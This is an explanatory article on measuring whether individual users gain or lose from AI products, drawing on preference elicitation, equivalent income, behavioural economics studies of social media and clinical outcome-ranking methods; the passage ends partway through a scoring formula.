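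Nobody had to go through with the deal, and people may answer differently when real money is at stake. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the bias probably affects every wave of the survey, so the change over time is more reliable than the level. To test the level, an evaluator can ask each user for the smallest payment she would accept to stop using the product, then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she receives the offer and has to stop. Otherwise she keeps the product. She has no reason to exaggerate, because her figure doesn't affect the size of the offer, and asking for too much could make her miss a deal she would have liked.

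This procedure also gives a number for every participant. The American surveys got only one yes-or-no answer from each person, so someone who refused $20 might have wanted $21 or $2,000. Those answers are enough to estimate a national total, but not to identify which users have more to gain than to lose.

### What the $172 billion leaves out

The tracker's glossary describes WTA as a measure of consumer surplus, which is the value of a product to its user beyond what she pays for it. If a chatbot is worth $60 a month to a subscriber and costs her $20, she should accept $40 to give it up for a month, because she also stops paying for it. In principle, her answer is also net of any harms she knows about, so she will ask for less if she knows the chatbot makes her anxious.

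But a WTA reflects only the gains and losses that users know about and think of when they answer. The Turkish students who practised with GPT Base didn't believe they had learned less, so they would have had no reason to subtract that loss from their price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their work is not a full welfare analysis, and list "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise among the effects it doesn't account for.

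A loss of skill can even raise a user's WTA. Suppose a report takes her three hours alone and one hour with the assistant. To give up the assistant, she would want payment for two extra hours of work per report. After two years of relying on it, she needs five hours to write a report alone, so she wants payment for four extra hours. Her WTA has doubled, although the assistant does no more for her than it did at the start. This happens because WTA measures the difference between keeping the product and losing it today, while the net individual effect is the difference between having it and never having had it.

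The method also can't record negative values. The lowest offer was $1, and the formula for the mean can't go below zero. Most people who disliked a chatbot would stop using it, but habit or social pressure may keep some of them using it. The method counts a user who would be better off without AI as a small gain or as nothing, so the $172 billion total includes gains but no losses. An evaluator looking for users who end up worse off should let people say that they would stop for free, or that they would pay to stop.

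### Equivalent income

Equivalent income expresses a person's whole situation as one amount of money, using her own weights. It is the income she would find as good as her present situation if every other aspect of her life were at a fixed reference level. Burone and Decancq (2023), in *Measuring multidimensional well-being when preferences differ*, explain it as income minus what the person would pay to reach that level. They asked Dutch adults about a life with perfect health and perfect social relations, and found that people would give up an average of 24% of their income for it. Someone on €1,800 a month who would give up that share has an equivalent income of €1,368.

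To apply the idea to an AI product, an evaluator can take the user's life without the product as the reference:

1. Record the user's income, say $3,000 a month.
2. Describe what the product has changed. In this example, it saves her time and makes her more anxious.
3. Find out what each change is worth to her. She values the time at $100 a month and would pay $150 a month to be rid of the extra anxiety.
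4. Calculate the income that would be just as good without the product: 3,000 + 100 − 150 = $2,950.

Without the product, her equivalent income is her actual income, $3,000. With it, her equivalent income is $2,950, so her net individual effect is −$50 a month. Another user with the same time saving and anxiety might mind the anxiety less and pay only $60 to get rid of it. His equivalent income would rise by $40, so the product would benefit him.

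Burone and Decancq stress that choosing the reference level is an ethical decision. The choice can't change the verdict for a single user with consistent preferences, because her equivalent income will be higher in whichever situation she prefers, with or without the product. But it can change the size of the difference and the ranking of two people. Someone in poor health who would give up almost all her income to be well has a very low equivalent income if the reference is perfect health, and a much higher one if the reference is her present health.

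### The whole bundle and its parts

The sum in step 4 assumes that the value of the time doesn't depend on the anxiety. If the user spends her free hours worrying, they may be worth only $40 to her, and the two changes together cost her $110 a month rather than $50. Or the free hours may help her recover, so that the anxiety costs her only $90 and she comes out $10 ahead. Her answers about the separate changes could be the same in either case, so evaluators can distinguish the cases only by asking about the bundle, meaning both changes together.

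Asking about each harm separately can also produce offers that total more than a person can pay. Someone with $500 a month to spare might offer $200 of it to avoid each of five harms, for a total of $1,000. She may also give a harm more attention when a researcher asks about it on its own than she does in her daily life.

When a user puts a price on the whole product, she can account for interactions between its effects that she has experienced, but she may leave out effects she has forgotten or never noticed. She can include those if she prices each effect separately and the evaluator tells her what the trial found.

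The evaluator should therefore ask the same people about both the bundle and its parts. She can describe the two lives in full, including any measured loss of unaided skill, and ask each user which one they would choose and how much money would change their mind. Then she can ask about each part separately. If the parts add up to −$50 but the bundle comes to +$10, she should find out whether the user was considering an interaction between the parts or had overlooked something. If it was an interaction, the price of the bundle is the better guide.

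### Choice experiments

Many people find it hard to name a price for anxiety but can say which of two products they would prefer. Discrete choice experiments rely on this. The researcher lists a product's main attributes, chooses several levels for each, and combines them into imaginary products. Participants choose between two at a time, often with the option of taking neither, and a statistical model estimates the attribute weights that best explain their choices.

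Suppose students choose between study assistants that differ in their effect on marks, their effect on unaided scores, and their price. The model might give each assistant this score:

0.05 × change in marks + 0.10 × change in unaided score − 0.02 × monthly price in dollars

For the student who wants to write for a living, one point of unaided score is then worth as much as two points of marks, or $5 a month (0.10 divided by 0.02). A free assistant that raises her marks by 6 points and lowers her unaided score by 4 gets 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, which is equivalent to losing $5 a month. If doing without an assistant scores zero, the usual version of the model predicts that students with these weights would choose this assistant about 48% of the time. The share is above zero because the model allows for reasons for choosing it that the researcher can't see.

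A choice experiment produces weights only for the attributes the researcher includes. *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?* (Benedetti and Blasco, 2026) describes a registered choice experiment for 2,310 students aged 18 to 25 in six European countries. Each student makes eight choices between chatbot subscriptions that differ in price, accuracy, privacy, usage limits, type of task and limits on images. The results can show how much students would pay for a more accurate chatbot, but not how much skill they would give up for one, because the attributes don't include lost skill or dependence.

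An evaluator of trade-offs could copy one part of their design. Before the choices, a random half of the students read that basic AI skills raise a job applicant's chances of an interview by about 20%, so the researchers can see whether this information changes what students would pay. An evaluator could instead show a random half the results of a withdrawal test. If students who learn that an assistant lowers unaided scores value it much less, then the prices given by uninformed students are a poor measure of their interests.

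Researchers normally estimate average weights for a group. As the example of the 1.2-unit gain showed, average weights give the wrong mean effect if the people who suffer a loss are also the people who mind it most. Eight choices per student are too few to estimate each student's six weights with any precision. The threshold technique is often a simpler way to get individual weights. The evaluator describes a fixed benefit and raises the harm step by step until the participant refuses. For example, she might offer a student 6 more points of marks and ask whether he would accept a loss of 1 point unaided, then 2, then 3, and so on. A student who accepts a loss of 3 but refuses 4 weights an unaided point at between 1.5 and 2 points of marks.

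### How drug and device regulators use preferences

Regulators of medical products have faced this problem for years, because nearly every treatment can help and harm the same patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used preference studies in several decisions about devices. One involved home dialysis machines, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients needed a trained partner in the room because of the risk of serious accidents, which are rare. According to FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making*, a manufacturer's survey showed that some patients would accept the risk to do dialysis at home alone, which informed the agency's decision to widen the machine's approved use. The Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC) describes this as the first clearance through the FDA's 510(k) route informed by numerical data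 on patients' preferences.

It is hard to tell how much such studies affect a decision. RTI International's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* describes a survey of 540 adults with obesity, which the FDA had when it approved the Maestro weight-loss device. RTI, whose researchers worked on the survey, says it isn't possible to know how much weight the agency gave it.

*Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (FDA, March 2026) replaces the FDA's 2016 guidance for device makers and extends it from approval decisions to the whole life of a device, from early trials to enforcement. The guidance is not legally binding, and companies don't have to submit preference data.

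The main document for drugs, *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, is still a draft. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common rules, endorsed it for public consultation in November 2025. The final version is due in 2027, according to *ICH E22*, a conference session by ISPOR, a professional society for health economists. Preference studies will not be mandatory, and they don't replace evidence that a drug is safe and works, as Pignatti of the European Medicines Agency points out.

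Much of the draft also applies to chatbots. ICH warns that many methods assume participants judge each attribute independently, which raises the problem of the bundle and its parts again. It advises researchers to cover the range of effects they expect in the trial, because extrapolating beyond the levels in the survey is generally unsafe. If students have only considered losses of up to 5 points, an evaluator can't assume that a loss of 20 is four times as bad as a loss of 5. Researchers should also check for participants who choose an obviously inferior option or rush through the questions, and for AI-generated respondents.

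The draft also allows for weighting the parts of a combined trial outcome by preferences. Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018), in *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, had already applied weights from a choice experiment to trial results for epilepsy drugs to compare the drugs by their expected value to patients. An evaluator of an AI product could combine a preference survey with a trial in the same way.

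### Whose weights to use

Developers could save time by asking experts for the weights, such as doctors for a health app or teachers for a study assistant. But the ICH draft says that professionals' preferences should not replace patients', and a small survey in Utah suggests why. Finer, Pulia and colleagues (2025), in *A desirability of outcome ranking for adults with non-severe community-acquired pneumonia*, asked 25 physicians and 20 patients hospitalized with pneumonia to rank nine outcomes, each describing a patient two weeks after an emergency visit.

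The two groups' rankings differed significantly for seven of the nine outcomes. Patients ranked nausea and vomiting as worse than physicians did, along with infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that can cause severe diarrhoea after antibiotics. Physicians gave worse ranks to going back to hospital, a drug-resistant urinary infection, mild breathlessness and death. Both groups generally ranked death as the worst outcome, but three patients preferred it to at least one other outcome.

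Seven out of nine overstates the disagreement. In a ranking, anyone who moves nausea down has to move something else up, so one real difference of opinion can produce several significant results. Finer and colleagues also simplified the descriptions for patients, and the wording could account for some of the gap. But the pattern makes sense, because patients have to live with the nausea, while doctors usually track readmission and death.

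The disagreement could change the result of a trial. Suppose a stronger antibiotic prevents 5 readmissions per 100 patients but causes 10 more cases of nausea. If a readmission is three times as bad as a case of nausea, the drug's benefit outweighs its harm by 15 to 10. If a readmission is only one and a half times as bad, the harm outweighs the benefit by 10 to 7.5. A ranking of the outcomes can't settle this, because it doesn't show how much worse one is than another.

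Finer and colleagues suggest analysing a trial with both sets of rankings to see whether the conclusion changes. The net individual effect uses each user's own weights, so experts are more useful for telling her how likely a harm is and what it is like. Past experience also affects how people weigh harms. A patient adviser to the pneumonia study who had already had *C. difficile* said avoiding another case would be their most important goal. A user who has never lost a skill or become attached to a chatbot may misjudge how much she would mind.

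### When people don't know

Some people can't say what they would trade. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026), 2,050 Dutch adults could answer "Don't know", and 26% did.

Their method narrows down a person's equivalent income by repeatedly halving the range it could fall in. A woman with €1,800 a month first chooses between her present life and a life with €900, perfect health and perfect social relations. If she prefers her present life, the next offer is €1,350. If she then prefers the alternative, her equivalent income lies between €900 and €1,350, and the next offer is €1,125. After ten answers the range is less than €2 wide. If she says "Don't know" at €1,125, the questions stop, and the researchers know only that her equivalent income is between €900 and €1,350.

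To rank people, the researchers have to turn each range into one number:

equivalent income = (1 − α) × lowest value + α × highest value

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that the researcher picks. Using the lowest value (α = 0) sounds cautious, because it doesn't overlook anyone who might be badly off. In practice, 65% of the people it placed in the bottom tenth had answered "Don't know", and their average income was not far below that of the whole sample. Many were there mainly because their range was wide. With the highest value (α = 1), only 20% of the bottom tenth had answered "Don't know", and fewer than half of the people in the first group were still in it. Burone and Decancq conclude that no choice of α is neutral.

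They also argue that "Don't know" mostly reflects real difficulty rather than carelessness, since people took longer over the questions they couldn't answer. That is plausible, but confusion probably played a part too, since people who found the questions unclear were more likely to say "Don't know". According to the earlier draft by Burone and Decancq, 17% of respondents failed to choose the alternative in a practice question where it offered the same income with perfect health and social relations. These respondents then received an extra explanation.

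An evaluator of a single product can often leave the range as it is. Suppose the user who gains $100 worth of time can say only that the anxiety is as bad for her as losing between $120 and $180. Her net effect is between −$80 and −$20, so she is worse off either way. If her range were $60 to $150 instead, the net effect would be between −$50 and +$40, and the evaluator should record it as "unclear". Recording the midpoint, −$5, would count her as worse off based on a figure she didn't give.

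Even a confident answer depends on how the researcher asks. *Eliciting preferences for well-being measurement* (da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues, 2025) tried four methods on almost 2,000 French respondents and found large differences in the resulting values. In the halving method, the first offer is always half of the person's income, which may pull later answers towards that figure. If two methods disagree about whether a user gains or loses, the evaluator should treat that user as unclear too.

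### The effect of income on money values

Someone with more money will usually pay more to avoid the same harm. Suppose two users suffer equal anxiety and each would give up 5% of their income to be rid of it. For the user on $2,000 a month that is $100, and for the user on $10,000 it is $500. This difference doesn't distort the assessment of whether either user is better off overall, because each user's gains and losses are measured in dollars that are worth the same to that user.

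Adding up dollars across users, however, can give a different result from adding up shares of income. If a product gives the richer user a net gain of $300 and the poorer user a net loss of $100, the total is +$200. As shares of their incomes, the gain is 3% and the loss is 5%, so the total is negative. In the American surveys, income was only weakly related to how much people wanted to be paid to go a month without AI, so adding dollars may not have distorted the $172 billion figure much. The distortion could be larger for a lasting harm, such as the loss of a skill that someone needs for work.

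Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to a dollar that goes to someone who is worse off. Samson, Schokkaert and colleagues did this for blood pressure treatments in France in *Fairness in cost-benefit analysis*. They based the weights on equivalent income, so that poor health counts as well as poverty. Dividing each net effect by the user's income is a cruder version of the same idea. It treats a dollar as worth five times as much to the user on $2,000 as to the user on $10,000, which is an ethical judgement that the evaluator should state. Measuring in hours instead of dollars doesn't avoid that judgement, because an hour is worth more to a parent with two jobs than to someone with free afternoons.

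## When users' choices are a poor guide to their welfare

The price a user puts on a product is usually good evidence of what it is worth to her. The evidence is weaker when the benefit is immediate but the harm comes later. A student who gets an essay from an assistant at midnight can go straight to bed, but she does worse in an exam several months later. She may know this and still give it too little weight when she asks for the essay.

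Suppose the help brings her a benefit of 10 now and a loss of 15 later, and that when choosing she counts later losses at only 60%. She sees a net gain of 10 − 0.6 × 15 = +1 and uses the assistant. Without that discount, the result is 10 − 15 = −5. Economists call her tendency present bias, which means giving the present more weight when choosing than when planning ahead. The 6 units of loss she leaves out are an internality, a harm that people impose on their later selves and do not fully count when they choose.

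A week earlier, she would have chosen differently:

| | Gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| At midnight | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| A week earlier | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Without the bias | 10 | 15 | −5 |

A week ahead, the gain and the loss both lie in the future, so she counts both at 60% and plans to write the essay herself. At midnight she changes her mind. This reversal distinguishes present bias from ordinary impatience. A classmate might care less about the exam than about that night, and to the same degree a week ahead as at midnight. He would plan to use the assistant and then use it. In his case the −5 would be the evaluator's opinion, not his own.

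Naivety is the failure to foresee such a reversal. If the student expects to give in, she can ask a friend to change her password until the essay is due, but if she is naive, she won't bother because she feels sure she will do the work. The payment she would need to give up the tool therefore depends on when she is asked. At midnight she would want at least 1 to do without it that night, but she would need no payment to give it up for an essay due next month.

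### Why a habit alone proves no mistake

Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published a theory of rational addiction, in which people know this and allow for it from the start. Someone who takes up an assistant may expect to depend on it within a year and decide that the hours it saves are worth it. Her use will rise and stopping will be unpleasant, but she has not made a mistake. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) add in *Digital Addiction* that a habit can come from learning or investment that benefits the user.

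The evaluator therefore needs evidence that people's choices conflict with their own plans. Rising use and distress at stopping are not enough to show that people are making a mistake. Even the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who came to like a chatbot less and miss it more might have accepted that outcome in advance.

### Paying people to stop, and letting them set limits

Allcott and colleagues looked for such conflicts in social media use. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The average was 153 minutes a day. The researchers then assigned two treatments, each by a separate lottery.

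The first treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The researchers told participants about it three weeks beforehand to see whether they would prepare for it. The second treatment was a tool for setting daily time limits on apps. Participants didn't have to set limits and weren't paid for doing so. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people who reached a limit could get extra time, though some versions made them wait up to 20 minutes for it.

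| What the researchers observed | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Use while the payment ran | 56 minutes a day less (39%) | Much of the time is worth under $2.50 an hour |
| Use in the two three-week periods afterwards | 19, then 12 minutes less | Habit formation |
| Use in the three weeks before the payment | 5 minutes less | Little preparation |
| Use with the limit tool, over 12 weeks | 22 minutes less (16%) | Self-control problems |
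| Average price people would pay to keep the tool for three weeks | $4.20 | Awareness of those problems |
| The control group's forecasts of its own use | 6 minutes a day too low | Slight naivety |

The third row is a test of rational addiction. A person who took her habit into account would cut down early, because a weaker habit would make the payment easier to earn. The 5-minute drop came mostly in the first half of the waiting period, when preparation should have mattered least. In the second half, people cut down by about 2 minutes a day, rather than the 16 expected of fully forward-looking people. Yet they correctly predicted that the payment would go on reducing their use after it ended, so they seem to have known about the habit without acting on it.

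The evidence on self-control comes from people's use of the limit tool. In the final three weeks, long after the last survey that walked people through it, 78% of those who had the tool still kept limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, so novelty is unlikely to explain why they used it.

### How 22 minutes becomes 31%

The abstract's headline figure is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. It comes from a model, in four steps:

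1. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut daily use by 56 minutes, so it would take about $2.68 an hour to cut it by a full hour.
2. In its first three weeks, the limit tool cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. A charge of $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect (2.68 × 24.3 ÷ 60). The researchers take this as the size of the temptation, meaning that an hour on these apps seems worth $1.09 more at the moment of use than it did in advance.
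3. Habit enlarges the effect. One extra minute a day over three weeks adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three after that, and so on, for a total of 0.49. If temptation disappeared for good, use would fall in the long run by 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day.
4. 48 minutes is 31% of 153.

Only about half of the 31% rests directly on the experiment, which measured 16%. The other half comes from the third step, so the 31%, an estimate of the long run, is less certain than the 16%. If that step were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as habits faded, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. The 31% could also be too low, because the model assumes that the tool removed all temptation, although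 many people extended their limits, and most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried give a larger effect.

Overuse is also different from harm. Judging in advance, users value the excess time at between zero and minus $1.09 an hour. At the lower figure, and ignoring habit, the loss is about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 people would pay to keep the tool. In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction* (2026), the same three economists put the total loss for the United States at about $20 billion a year, and compare it with estimates that single platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their users. So nearly a third of the time someone spends on a product can go against her own plans, and she can still be much better off with it.

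That comparison omits any direct effect of past use on a person's life, because the experiment couldn't measure one. The omission could be serious when evaluating an AI assistant, since losing a skill is such an effect.

Participants also vary widely around the average. According to the brief, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

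### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had earlier tested what happens when people stop using Facebook altogether (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2019). They asked 2,743 American users the least they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The 61% who asked for less than $102 entered a lottery. The winners received $102 to stay off Facebook until just after the 2018 midterm elections, and the others kept using it as usual.

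People who left Facebook spent 15% less time following the news, and their score on an index of news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD. Some also felt cut off from friends or online groups. But they gained an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 SD, with small improvements in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression. About 80% thought the break had been good for them. These averages can't show whether the people whose news knowledge fell were the ones who felt better.

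The researchers also measured whether the break changed how much people valued Facebook. At the start, both groups said how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for a second four-week period. They answered again after the first four weeks, which only one group had spent off Facebook. The amount that group asked for fell by $14 to $18, or up to 14%, relative to the control group's. A rational addict would have foreseen the break's effect on her and allowed for it in her first answer, so the fall suggests that people learned something or hadn't taken their habit into account.

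The true fall may be smaller. The treatment group had just seen the $102 offer when they gave their first answers, and seeing that figure seems to have raised those answers. If that effect faded over the month, part of the measured fall did not come from a change in how they valued Facebook.

Even after the break, most people wanted a lot of money to stay off Facebook, although their questionnaire answers suggested that they were happier without it. Allcott and colleagues leave open which measure should count, and whether the price before or after the break is the better guide, since a user who has been away has both more experience and a weaker habit. Neither the price nor the questionnaire fully measures the net individual effect, because the price probably includes things that the questionnaire misses, such as news and invitations, while the questionnaire picks up moods that people don't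 connect with Facebook.

The evidence on later behaviour is mixed. Several weeks after the break, people who had taken it reported using the Facebook app 23% less than the control group. Among iPhone owners who copied the figure from their phone's records, the difference was only 8% and not significant.

### Self-control and AI

Both experiments concern social media. There don't yet seem to be comparable estimates for AI of the share of use caused by self-control problems, or of how a break changes users' valuations. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries describing addictive use and found three types: escapist role-play, attachment to a companion, and long chains of questions that users couldn't stop asking. But posts by people describing their addiction can't show how common it is. *Early Signals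 of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows participants in an earlier experiment for a year to see what predicts high scores on a questionnaire about problematic use. This is useful for identifying people at risk, but a questionnaire score doesn't show how much AI use they would have chosen in advance.

The 31% figure should not carry over to study assistants. Social media mainly takes up users' time, whereas an assistant saves time, and the harm depends on what the student asks it to do. A 20-minute daily limit would do little for a student who can copy an answer in ten seconds. An evaluator could instead let students decide each Sunday whether the assistant will give full answers or only hints in the coming week. If many choose hints on Sunday and try to switch to full answers on Wednesday night, they have the kind of conflict Allcott and colleagues found.

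Researchers have begun to test smaller obstacles. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a study that added friction to individual exchanges with a chatbot. Its 24 participants tended to agree that they lacked control over their writing when they used such tools. Each session lasted about an hour, which is too short to observe a habit. The length of each exchange may also matter. Bao (2026) argues in *Just One More Clip* that short videos worsen self-control because each clip requires so little commitment, and the same could be true of a chatbot's replies.

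### When everyone else is using it

People can also buy something they would rather not exist, without any lapse of self-control. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, asked parents what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork. In the main experiment, 993 American parents gave a price for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price was about $11, or more than 60%, higher in the 80% case than in the 20% case. In a smaller experiment, each parent saw only the 20% case or the 80% case, and the average prices were $18 and $26 respectively.

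About half the parents in the main experiment also read that high school students who had used GPT scored nearly 20% lower in a later test without it. This result came from the Turkish trial, which tested students straight after practice, so the message made the harm sound more lasting than the evidence showed. On average, parents who read it now expected AI to harm quantitative skills rather than improve them, but they would pay just as much for it. However, 57% of them would have preferred that no student use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

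Information about harm does have some effect when it is strong enough. In a follow-up, parents also read a policy report's warning that the risks of AI in education may outweigh its benefits, and the average price fell, though it still rose with the number of other teenagers using AI. The working paper, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), reports that only half of those recruited correctly answered a question about how the pricing worked and that the rest could not continue, which is a further reason for caution.

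Here the parent pays, while the teenager gets the marks and loses the skill. The price therefore doesn't measure how much the teenager values either one. If the parent ignores the lost skill, that isn't an internality, because the harm falls on the teenager.

The result could also arise among pupils who foresee the later loss and have good self-control. Suppose that using AI lowers each pupil's later skill by 5 units and, when everyone uses it, gives nobody an advantage. A pupil who goes without while her classmates use it keeps her skill but falls behind, which leaves her 12 units worse off. She is better off using it, at −5 rather than −12, although everybody would be better off if nobody did. The net effect of AI use on her is +7 compared with being the only one without it, and −5 compared with a school where nobody has it.

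The parents' own explanations fit this account. Among those who wanted a ban but let their child use AI, the most common reason, given by only about 20%, was that the child would otherwise fall behind. Parents do not seem to have taken popularity as a sign of quality. When Bursztyn and colleagues told some parents that 80% of teenagers used AI and others that 40% did, the two groups rated its quality about equally and were about equally likely to want a ban.

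In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) measured the same conflict in dollars among more than 1,000 American college students. TikTok users would pay an average of $55 to keep their access for four weeks. But they would also pay $24 to have TikTok switched off for four weeks for everybody on campus, themselves included. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people feel they have to use a product they wish did not exist. An evaluator who asked only what users would pay to keep their own access would record a benefit of $55.

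The remedy depends on which problem users have. A student who can't stick to her plans for using an AI can benefit from a limit on her own account. If she uses it to keep up with her classmates, the same limit would make her worse off, and she would want one that applies to the whole class.

### Correcting choices without taking them over

The case for correcting users' choices is that users can end up better off by their own standards. In the social media model, a charge of $1.09 an hour would reduce use to the level people would have chosen in advance. According to the brief on digital addiction, self-control problems have already led governments to intervene in the markets for cigarettes, alcohol and sugary drinks.

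Critics call this paternalistic. An evaluator who calls the student's choice at midnight a mistake has to decide that the plan she made a week earlier was right. That is often reasonable, but at midnight she may know something she didn't know when she made the plan, such as that she has a fever. Evaluators can also mistake their own tastes for a bias in other people, and call any use they dislike an internality. A charge or a ban also affects everyone, including the 42% of participants in the social media experiment who thought they used their phone the right amount.

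The objection is much weaker if the evaluator relies on what users think after reflection. A limit that someone sets on herself is good evidence of what she thinks, because nobody else has decided that she uses the product too much. But how many people set limits depends heavily on how the limits are offered. Only 5% of the people recruited for the social media experiment already used an app to restrict their phone use, yet 89% of those with the researchers' tool set a limit that would have cut their usual use. Acland and Chow offered similar tools to players of an online game, and about 25% used them. Offering the tools made sessions 2.8% shorter and 6.1% less frequent, but players kept playing for 5.5% more weeks, so a limit can keep people using a product that they might otherwise have quit.

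Low demand for limits doesn't prove that a product is harmless. A naive user sees no need for a limit, and according to the brief, adolescents may not yet have a settled view of how much use is good for them.

A short delay is a gentler correction than a ban. If temptation fades quickly, a user who has to wait two minutes for more time is deciding about the near future rather than the present, so her decision should be closer to her plan. She can still go ahead if she has a good reason. The brief also proposes a way to tell addictive features from enjoyable ones, since both increase use. An evaluator can ask people before they start whether they want a feature, because people choosing in advance would refuse only the addictive ones.

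One advantage of asking users to value a product again after a break is that they have then lived both with and without it. The second valuation can mislead if the break was too short for them to find substitutes, or if they miss the product less only because they have forgotten what it did for them.

Even careful reflection depends on who leads it. In *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview 2,719 social media users. In some conversations the AI guided people to their own reasons for changing, in others it had them weigh up the decision, and in others it gave unsolicited advice. All three approaches made people see greater downsides to social media and feel more motivated to change. An evaluator who wants users' considered judgement should therefore test more than one set of questions, including one that gives equal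 time to what users would lose by stopping.

If a student rejects the assistant when she plans her term, and again after a month without it, the evaluator has good reason to rely on those judgements rather than on her choice to use it at midnight. If the two judgements conflict, the assistant's net effect on her is unclear.

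## Scoring each user's gains and losses together

An evaluator who knows what happened to each user, and roughly how much the outcomes matter to them, still has to combine each user's results before comparing the groups. Clinical researchers have several methods for this. Some rank each person's overall outcome, some score it, and some compare people one outcome at a time. These methods can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

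Suppose a university tests an AI assistant in a programming course by giving it to students chosen by lottery. At the end of term, the evaluator records whether each student finished the project and whether they can still program unaided.

| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Both (project done, skill kept) | 45% | 40% |
| Project only (project done, skill lost) | 35% | 10% |
| Skill only (project not done, skill kept) | 5% | 30% |
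| Neither | 15% | 20% |

A dashboard would show that the assistant raised the share of students who finished from 50% to 80% and lowered the share who kept their skill from 70% to 50%. It wouldn't show that 44% of those who finished with the assistant had lost the skill, compared with 20% of those who finished without it.

### Ranking whole outcomes

To use desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR), the evaluator first ranks the four outcomes from best to worst, ideally before the trial starts. Then she makes a pairwise comparison, in which she compares every student in the AI arm with every student in the control arm and counts who did better. The result is the DOOR probability:

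DOOR probability = share of pairs the AI student wins + ½ × share of ties

Suppose she ranks the outcomes in the order of the table. An AI student with both beats the 60% of control students who ended up with less. One with only the project beats 50%, and one with only the skill beats 20%. The AI student therefore wins 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 45.5% of pairs. Another 26% are ties, which count as half, so the DOOR probability is 45.5 + 13 = 58.5%. A probability of 50% would favor neither group, so the assistant looks helpful.

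If she ranks the skill above the project, the two middle outcomes change places. The AI student then wins only 35.5% of pairs, and the DOOR probability falls to 48.5%, which changes the verdict even though the students' results are the same.

Hamasaki and colleagues recommend three to six categories and warn against choosing outcomes that favour one treatment. They also point out that two groups can have different results even when the DOOR probability is 50%. For example, if one assistant leaves every student in the middle category and another puts half at the top and half at the bottom, the DOOR probability is exactly 50%.

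### An antibiotic with fewer failures and more complications

Hamasaki and colleagues reanalysed a trial of two antibiotics, doripenem and levofloxacin, for complicated urinary tract infections, with 374 patients in each arm. They ranked each patient's outcome on five levels: alive with none, one, two or three bad events, or dead. The bad events were treatment failure, an infectious complication and a serious adverse event.

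| Outcome | Doripenem | Levofloxacin | Difference per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 21.7% | 30.2% | 86 fewer |
| Infectious complication | 6.1% | 1.3% | 48 more |
| Serious adverse event | 6.7% | 3.7% | 29 more |
| Death | 0.3% | 0% | 3 more |

For a yes-or-no outcome, the DOOR probability is 50% plus half the difference between the two groups' percentages. It was 54.3% for treatment failure (95% confidence interval 51.1 to 57.4), which favoured doripenem, and 47.6% for infectious complications (46.2 to 49.0), which favoured the comparison group. Both results were statistically significant. For the patient's whole outcome, the DOOR probability was 51.0% (47.6 to 54.3), so the trial found no clear difference overall.

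That near-tie depends on counting every non-fatal event equally. Per 1,000 patients, doripenem caused 86 fewer treatment failures, 48 more infectious complications and 29 more of the third type of event, for a net reduction of 9 events. The weighted total favours doripenem by 95 if a patient minds treatment failure twice as much as the other events, but goes against it by 39 if she minds infectious complications twice as much. The equal weights came from a survey of clinicians, who considered the three events about equally important.

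The ranking also shows how often multiple bad events happened to the same patient. With doripenem, 27 more patients per 1,000 had no bad event, but 19 more had two. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial ended, so the result illustrates the method but is not strong evidence about the drug.

Small effects can also add up. Hamasaki and colleagues used the same method to reanalyse a trial of remdesivir in patients hospitalised with COVID-19. The drug did slightly better than placebo on deaths, mechanical ventilation and serious adverse events. None of these differences was significant alone, but the overall DOOR probability was 53.3% (50.8 to 55.9). An AI product with several small harms could likewise be clearly bad for its users even if no single harm reaches significance.

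### Grading outcomes, and the tipping line

Partial credit analysis accounts for how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking leaves out. It scores each outcome from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, and the evaluator compares the average score in the two arms.

In the course trial, let a student with both get 100, one with the project only get *x*, one with the skill only get *y*, and one with neither get 0. The averages are:

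AI arm: 45 + 0.35*x* + 0.05*y*

Control arm: 40 + 0.10*x* + 0.30*y*

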